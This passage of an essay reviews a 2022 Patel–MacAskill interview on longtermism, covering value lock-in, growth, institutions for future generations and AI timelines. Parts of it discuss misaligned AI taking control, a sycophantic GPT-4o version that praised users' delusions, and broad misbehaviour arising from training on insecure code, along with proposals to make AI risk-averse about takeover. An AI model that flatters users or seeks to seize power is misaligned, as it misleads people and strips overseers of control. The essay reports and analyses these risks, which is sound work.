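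Hanson adds that no power on Earth could rule forever, because expanding alien civilisations would arrive in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that aliens could end a lock-in, but counts anything that lasts millions of years as one.

By 2025 MacAskill had come to think that settling space could itself have lasting effects. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first may keep them. First come, first served would favour whichever groups were most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Even if owners later traded or gave away some systems, the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. The race to settle could also start soon after AI begins to speed up technology, because Forethought estimates that the sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the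 galaxy and to every other galaxy they could reach.

This is compatible with his answer to Patel. The settlements might have many different values, but the share of the universe under each set of values could stay roughly fixed. MacAskill calls this persistent path-dependence, meaning an effect that could easily not have occurred, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes civilisation's expected value. He prefers the term to "lock-in" because it also covers rulers who could change course but never do.

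### How temporary power could become permanent

A government could extend its hold on power in stages, without starting from a plan for a million years. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

To reach escape velocity, though, each period of rule must make the next one considerably safer, not just longer. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they have less than an even chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, and they will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Past dynasties did not manage to reduce their risk in this way, but AI might make it possible.

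MacAskill also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. A one in three chance that this century settles the outcome would reduce the expected variance by a third. The reduction would be about the same if the century were certain to shift the odds to 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, without settling the outcome.

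The later estimate of one in three covers every lasting influence on the future, including extinction, so it isn't the chance of lock-in alone. The 10% MacAskill gave Patel was the probability of one event, global control before space settlement, so the higher figure doesn't mean he had become three times as worried since the interview.

### Whose values would the AI serve?

The interview largely assumed that powerful people would be able to choose their AI's goals. Kelsey Piper thinks this is the less likely outcome. She argues that current training methods give AI systems goals that their makers did not choose and don't understand, and that this could become catastrophic as the systems grow more powerful. She considers such misaligned AI the greater danger. MacAskill, she reports, put the chance of losing control to such systems at around 3% this century, and most longtermists are considerably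 more pessimistic.

The disagreement affects what a longtermist should do. If people are likely to succeed in giving AI their own goals, it matters a great deal whether those goals are good. If they are likely to fail, persuading the public to adopt better values won't help much, because the AI won't serve those values.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives some support to MacAskill. An institution that wanted to fix its values would need only human-level AI whose goals were close enough to its own, and it could spend a long time testing them. It could also ban more capable but less reliable systems. But an institution would have these advantages only after it had beaten its rivals. Companies and countries still racing each other have much less time for testing, and Piper worries about what they will build during the race.

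Misaligned AI would not keep the future open either. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to solve alignment, rule by misaligned AI will probably replace ordinary human politics. MacAskill argued in 2025 that such an AI would probably build its own civilisation, so preventing a takeover would improve the distant future only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Piper's objection leaves the case for lasting effects largely intact, but it weakens the case for trying to influence them by improving human values.

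MacAskill has since put more emphasis on the character of AI models. In February 2026, according to Wiblin, he argued that it is the most underrated way to bring about a good future. Patel also wants AIs to have a robust moral sense, so that they can refuse a terrible order as Petrov did. He hopes that companies will write different constitutions, the documents that set out their models' values, and that users will choose among them. This would preserve some variety as long as no single constitution came to govern most of the workforce. If one did, AIs that would refuse to serve a despot might also refuse to help a later generation with good reasons to change its mind.

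## Choosing between economic growth, institutions, moral change and AI

Someone who accepts that AI could permanently lock in values still has to decide what to work on now. MacAskill's book compares humanity to a teenager whose choices will shape a long life. Patel replied that people also think teenagers are too quick to ignore tradition and adults' advice. He asked whether we should therefore be "Burkean Longtermists" and reject claims of esoteric threats that rest on an inside view, meaning a judgement based on the details of one case rather than on how similar cases turned out.

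The label refers to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, had published an essay under that name on his blog, For Our Posterity, on 26 July 2021, a year before the interview. Patel didn't mention the essay, but he had very probably read it, because he used both its title and its phrase "inside-view".

In *Burkean Longtermism*, Aschenbrenner shares MacAskill's concern for posterity but bases it on what people inherit from their ancestors and pass on to their descendants, rather than on the equal worth of everyone who will ever live. He thinks inherited habits and institutions deserve a strong presumption in their favour, because so many confident beliefs have been overturned over time. He suggests that a medieval longtermist might have concluded that the best plan was to spread fundamentalist Christianity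 by force. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on experiment, competition and the correction of errors. He would also promote what has done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guard against war, plague and tyranny.

Judging by that list, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill disagree less than Patel's question implied. Aschenbrenner also prioritizes pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, so AI is the only one of MacAskill's main worries that looks esoteric by Aschenbrenner's standard. He even calls it ironic that people who care about the next billion years spend their time on making AI go well. He has since made AI his main subject, and Patel interviewed him about it in June 2024.

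MacAskill told Patel that he held the opposite of the Burkean view. People tend to copy what others think even when they don't understand why it works, and this served hunter-gatherers well because their world hardly changed. Today the economy grows about 3.5% a year, doubling every twenty years or so, and new technologies keep arriving. He concluded that people now have to work things out from first principles.

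This is a good reply to someone who trusts old customs for what they prescribe, since a custom that protected a village from famine contains no information about engineered viruses. It is a weaker reply to Aschenbrenner, who also trusts procedures for finding mistakes, which become more useful as the world changes faster. Reasoning from first principles also goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions. When Patel asked whether the movement would gain more from another historian than from another first-principles thinker, MacAskill agreed that the movement had very little historical knowledge and said he would love it to have more.

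### Backing what has worked before

Patel returned to the issue later in the interview, asking whether longtermists have a problem MacAskill had elsewhere attributed to scientists. MacAskill had said that scientists who try to maximise their impact might do worse, because they would neglect foundational research whose importance isn't obvious in advance. He accepted that longtermists face this risk, and said the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, might press the point. As he described their view, predicting the distant effects of an action is "a mug's game", so people should look for what has consistently done good and do more of it, which in practice means technological progress and economic growth.

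MacAskill objects to putting growth first mainly because growth has to stop, as he argued to Cowen on Conversations with Tyler a month before Patel's episode appeared. If output grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would multiply by about 10<sup>86</sup>. MacAskill estimates that there are 10<sup>67</sup> atoms within 10,000 light years, so each atom would have to yield about 10<sup>19</sup> times what the whole world produces today. Since growth must level off, speeding it up mostly means reaching the same plateau sooner. Reaching it ten years sooner adds roughly ten years at the plateau, whereas a change in values that made every year 1% better for a million years would be worth 10,000 of those years.

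The comparison favours values only if the 1% improvement lasts for a million years, which Cowen doubts anyone can arrange. Cowen also argued, more simply, that richer countries have better institutions, and he couldn't think of a country with a poor growth record whose institutions could fight off a serious threat to humanity. On this view, growth matters for the distant future because it helps civilisation survive that long. MacAskill largely accepted this. He compared the choice to investing and asked, "can you beat the market?" He thinks longtermists probably can, by picking specific risks to work on. Once they run out of good specific projects, he would have them promote innovation, democracy, trust and cooperation, because these have such a good record over the past two hundred years.

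Two centuries of economic growth is a short record for a policy meant to serve millennia, and anyone who relies on it is predicting that future growth will be as beneficial. Growth paid for nuclear weapons as well as vaccines, and its past benefits don't show that mistakes with the next technologies will be as easy to recover from.

### What good forecasts can and can't support

MacAskill admitted to Patel that he had no conclusive argument and that it might take a thousand years to find out who was right, but he offered some successful predictions. In January 2020, his Facebook feed was full of people alarmed about the coronavirus while official institutions were slow to react, and members of his movement had already worried about pandemics for years. He also cited Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and predicted that leading AI models would keep growing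 larger and more powerful.

The Covid example doesn't separate the two camps, since MacAskill said in the same answer that Cowen had also seen the pandemic coming. The prediction about AI has held up very well. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. This autumn, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

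But a longtermist needs more than a forecast that a technology will arrive. The action taken in response must also work, and its effect must last and still be good centuries later. Forecasts over a few years are almost no help in judging how long an effect will last. Suppose one reform has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year and another has a 99.99% chance. After ten years, their chances of still being in place are 99% and 99.9%, so an observer could not tell them apart. After 10,000 years, the first has a 0.005% chance of surviving and the second has a 37% chance.

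*More Against Longtermism* (2022), a blog post, quotes the critic Ben Chugg, who imagines someone in the year 1000 trying to influence the present, whose problems and desires that person could not have recognised. The comparison is fair for anyone who hopes to steer a society through a thousand years of ordinary change. MacAskill can answer that preventing extinction doesn't require knowing what people in the year 3000 will want. For values, even with a good forecasting record, he has to argue for lock-in, because a longtermist has to foresee only the next few decades if values stop changing this century.

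### Mill, coal and the vote

When Patel suggested that history might favour working on growth, MacAskill responded with the example of John Stuart Mill. Mill and other early utilitarians took future generations seriously, and their main worry was that Britain would run out of coal and leave its descendants poor. They greatly underestimated the supply of fossil fuels and didn't foresee that innovation would let the economy move to other energy sources. MacAskill thinks keeping the coal in the ground would probably have done harm, since Britain then burned too little to affect the climate much. Mill also campaigned in Parliament for women's suffrage, a cause that has lasted. MacAskill tentatively concluded that promoting better values is a safer way to help the future than managing its resources, though he called this "one historical data point".

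None of the strategies gives the right answer on both coal and women's suffrage. Backing growth would have led Mill to let Britain burn its coal, which was correct, but would have given him little reason to support women's suffrage. Respect for tradition would have counted against suffrage, which broke with nearly every inherited institution. Reasoning from first principles led Mill to the right answer on suffrage but the wrong one on coal.

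The suffrage example has the same weaknesses as the abolition example. We judge it a success by our own values, and other campaigners might have won the vote at about the same time without Mill.

MacAskill went further with Cowen, saying it was plausible, perhaps more likely than not, that people a century from now would see his generation's worries about AI and biological weapons the way he sees Mill's worry about coal. He took this as a reason to do things that are good on almost any view, and to build up resources for later, such as a larger number of careful and altruistic thinkers. After four years of progress in AI, it is much harder to imagine people looking back on the worry about AI as a false alarm, though the particular remedies could still turn out to be as mistaken as saving coal.

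### Institutions for people who don't exist yet

Patel asked how anyone would judge the performance of members of a legislative house devoted to future generations, which MacAskill had proposed in a paper. MacAskill said he was pessimistic about such bodies because future people can't lobby, but he described the best design he knew. A government would choose an assembly at random from the population. Thirty years later, a second assembly would assess how well the first one's policies had worked, and its verdict would determine the first members' pensions. After another thirty years, a third assembly would judge the second on both its policies and the fairness of its assessment, and so on.

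Without the third assembly, a verdict after thirty years would reward policies that look good in 2052 but do their damage in 2080. The third assembly gives members of the second a reason to mark such policies down, since their own pensions would depend on people who had lived through the damage. In principle this passes concern for the future along indefinitely, but only if every assembly leaves the system honest and intact. If each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that the system survives the 33 links in a thousand years is about 3%. Many members would also die before they were judged.

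MacAskill doubted it would work but wanted some country to try it. He mentioned a study in which people put on ceremonial robes, acted as trustees of the future, and recommended different policies from the ones they otherwise favoured. He also wanted skilled forecasters to publish a running estimate of the chance of war between great powers, which he thought would be far more important than a stock market index.

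Patel then compared these ideas with environmental review. Governments set up boards to assess how new projects would affect the environment, and groups with no plausible interest in the environment have used these boards to block projects that would have helped it. A board meant to protect the distant future would be even easier to abuse, because nobody could check its claims for decades. MacAskill called this "potentially a devastating worry". He said he didn't know what had gone wrong with environmental law or whether a better design could have prevented it.

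A founder who writes narrow rules to avoid capture risks having them become outdated. Benjamin Franklin left a thousand pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out after one hundred and two hundred years, but tied the money to apprentices in trades such as blacksmithing. ScotsCare, a charity from the early seventeenth century, still helps poor Scots in London, although London is now richer than much of Scotland. MacAskill would have had Franklin give the money for the general prosperity of the two cities. Patel replied that a broad purpose gives later trustees room to do things the founder would have hated. MacAskill answered that he expects people in the future to be more capable than we are, so he would let them interpret the goal. That is reasonable for a city fund, but it assumes that the trustees share the founder's broad aims, which the trustees of a captured institution do not.

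MacAskill ended up recommending narrow measures that help future people without claiming to represent them. His example was a law requiring laboratories that do dangerous biological research to carry liability insurance. If a laboratory had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, a fair premium would be at least $10 million a year, so the laboratory would have to pay for the risk now or reduce it. The insurer would have a reason to check the risk because its own money would be at stake. The scheme works less well for the worst accidents, since no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people.

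This retreat is still compatible with institutional longtermism, which Schmidt and Barrett (2023) define in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* as the view that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. They argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. An institutional longtermist can judge insurance law, courts or elections by their long-run effects without creating a body to represent future generations.

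### Is there enough time to change people's values?

Patel drew another objection from MacAskill's theory of moral change. If a new moral idea takes a century or more to spread, and the coming decades may be decisive, promoting better values looks too slow. MacAskill said that many people he respected expected AGI to bring extremely rapid technological progress within ten or twenty years. If they were right, he said, Patel was right too, and people who think they have ten years left should not spend them trying to improve the public's values in general.

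To everyone else, MacAskill replied that there was a good chance nothing so decisive would happen this century, in which case slow work could pay off very well. He also said that moral change can be quick, as the gay rights movement showed, and that effective altruism was growing at something like 30% a year.

A movement growing 30% a year multiplies nearly 14-fold in ten years. Whether that is enough depends on its starting size. The table assumes an illustrative 10,000 people at the start and shows how long the movement would take to reach 80 million, or 1% of a world population of eight billion.

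| Yearly growth | People after ten years | Years to reach 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26,000 | 94 |
| 20% | 62,000 | 49 |
| 30% | 138,000 | 34 |

Even at MacAskill's rate, it would take about 33 years to reach one person in a hundred, and few movements grow that fast for so long. This movement's growth faltered after FTX collapsed. New Giving What We Can pledges fell from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026. He said pledges were growing again by 20% to 30% a year. At that pace, they would pass the 2022 figure between 2027 and 2029.

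The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reports a similar pattern. Participation in its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20% to 25% in 2025, well above its target of 7.5% to 10%. The earlier decline was partly deliberate, since CEA chose not to pursue growth in 2024, according to its *Stewardship* strategy. If participation fell by about 10% in each of those two years, it was about the same at the end of 2025 as three years earlier. Growth of 30% a year would have more than doubled it. CEA counted about 10,000 people who engaged with its programmes beyond a one-off interaction in 2025, so the starting figure in the table is roughly realistic.

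These figures measure participation in one organisation's programmes, and people can adopt a movement's ideas without attending an event. Donations have also done better than membership. MacAskill estimates that giving to highly effective charities rose from about $1.2 or $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion in the latest year. But the timing objection is about how quickly a society's values change, and what has happened since 2022 supports Patel on that point.

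### Shaping the character of AI

A small group could still have a large influence if it reached the right people, and MacAskill's recent work takes this approach. His website describes his current subject as "AGI Preparedness", which includes the governance of space, the rights of AI systems and the values people should give them. He uses "character" to mean an AI's personality and dispositions, such as whether it flatters users, challenges them or refuses some requests. Hundreds of millions of people already ask AI models for advice on politics, ethics and their personal lives. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that as AI takes over more of the economy, choosing its character will be like choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, and that a handful of people in a few companies currently make that choice.

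This avoids much of the timing problem. Persuading 80 million people takes decades, but a company can use one update to change how a model talks to all its users. That speed also makes mistakes easy. MacAskill discussed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised users' delusions as insights. The episode also shows that a company can reverse such a change quickly, so a model's good character may not last. MacAskill thinks it could last if today's choices set a precedent for the design of superintelligent systems, or if AI advisers influence big decisions such as how a country responds to an attempted coup.

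MacAskill places possible AIs on a spectrum, from one that serves any purpose its owner has, like a hammer, to one that pursues only its own goals. He wants something in between, with mild and uncontroversial drives to benefit society. If a user asked about a moral dilemma, such an AI would help them reflect on their own values without telling them that a particular moral theory, such as Kant's, was right.

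Wiblin objected in the interview that a purely obedient AI might be safer, because a system with no goals of its own has no reason to seize power. MacAskill called this a great argument but wasn't sure whether it worked. He said that models learn from text written by people with goals, so a model given no goals may pick some up unpredictably, and it might be safer to give it good ones first. He also noted that researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, apparently because different kinds of bad behaviour go together in its training data. A model trained to obey any order might likewise take on the character of a person who would. He stressed that only experiments can settle the matter.

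MacAskill also proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that if they are misaligned, they prefer a modest certain reward to a gamble on taking over. Suppose an AI has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, people would have to offer it $500 trillion to make a deal as attractive as the gamble. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for far less, provided it believed that people would pay.

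He still favours narrow rules in politics. He thinks a halt to training new models now would do harm, because less scrupulous developers would catch up while everyone stockpiled chips. He would rather slow development once AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, and he wants governments to agree in advance on what counts as that point. Meanwhile, he wants the United States to require leading developers to publish a constitution for their AI and give strong evidence that the AI follows it and has no hidden goals. Regulators could check this today, as they could with insurance for laboratories.

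MacAskill no longer needs effective altruism to become a mass movement for these goals. He wants it to supply careful people who will take strange questions seriously. He says he isn't attached to the name, just as he believes women should have the vote but doesn't call himself a suffragette.

### How long is left?

Patel now expects superintelligence much sooner than he did even at the start of 2026, when he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In his essay of 13 November he writes that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. AI models have advanced fastest on well-defined problems with easily checked answers, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems, because a researcher can test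 whether a new method makes training more efficient. He also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, with most of the acceleration probably due to its use of AI.

This is the kind of inside-view forecast he asked MacAskill about rejecting in 2022. It isn't necessarily a reversal, since he was only asking. He was also among the doubters more recently, and says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that AI models' weakness at learning limited how useful they could be at work.

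In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better by improving only its software, without more computer chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence so far to give that a high probability.

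Even Erdil's median leaves little time for changing values one person at a time. A group of 10,000 people in 2026 growing at 25% a year would reach about 230,000 by 2040, or roughly three in every 100,000 people alive. But a median means there is an even chance that full automation comes later, and the world's values may not settle in the year it arrives. MacAskill can therefore still say, under Erdil's forecast, that slow moral work will be worthwhile if there turns out to be time for it. If Patel's forecast is right, anyone who wants to affect which values last would do better to work on the AI systems themselves.
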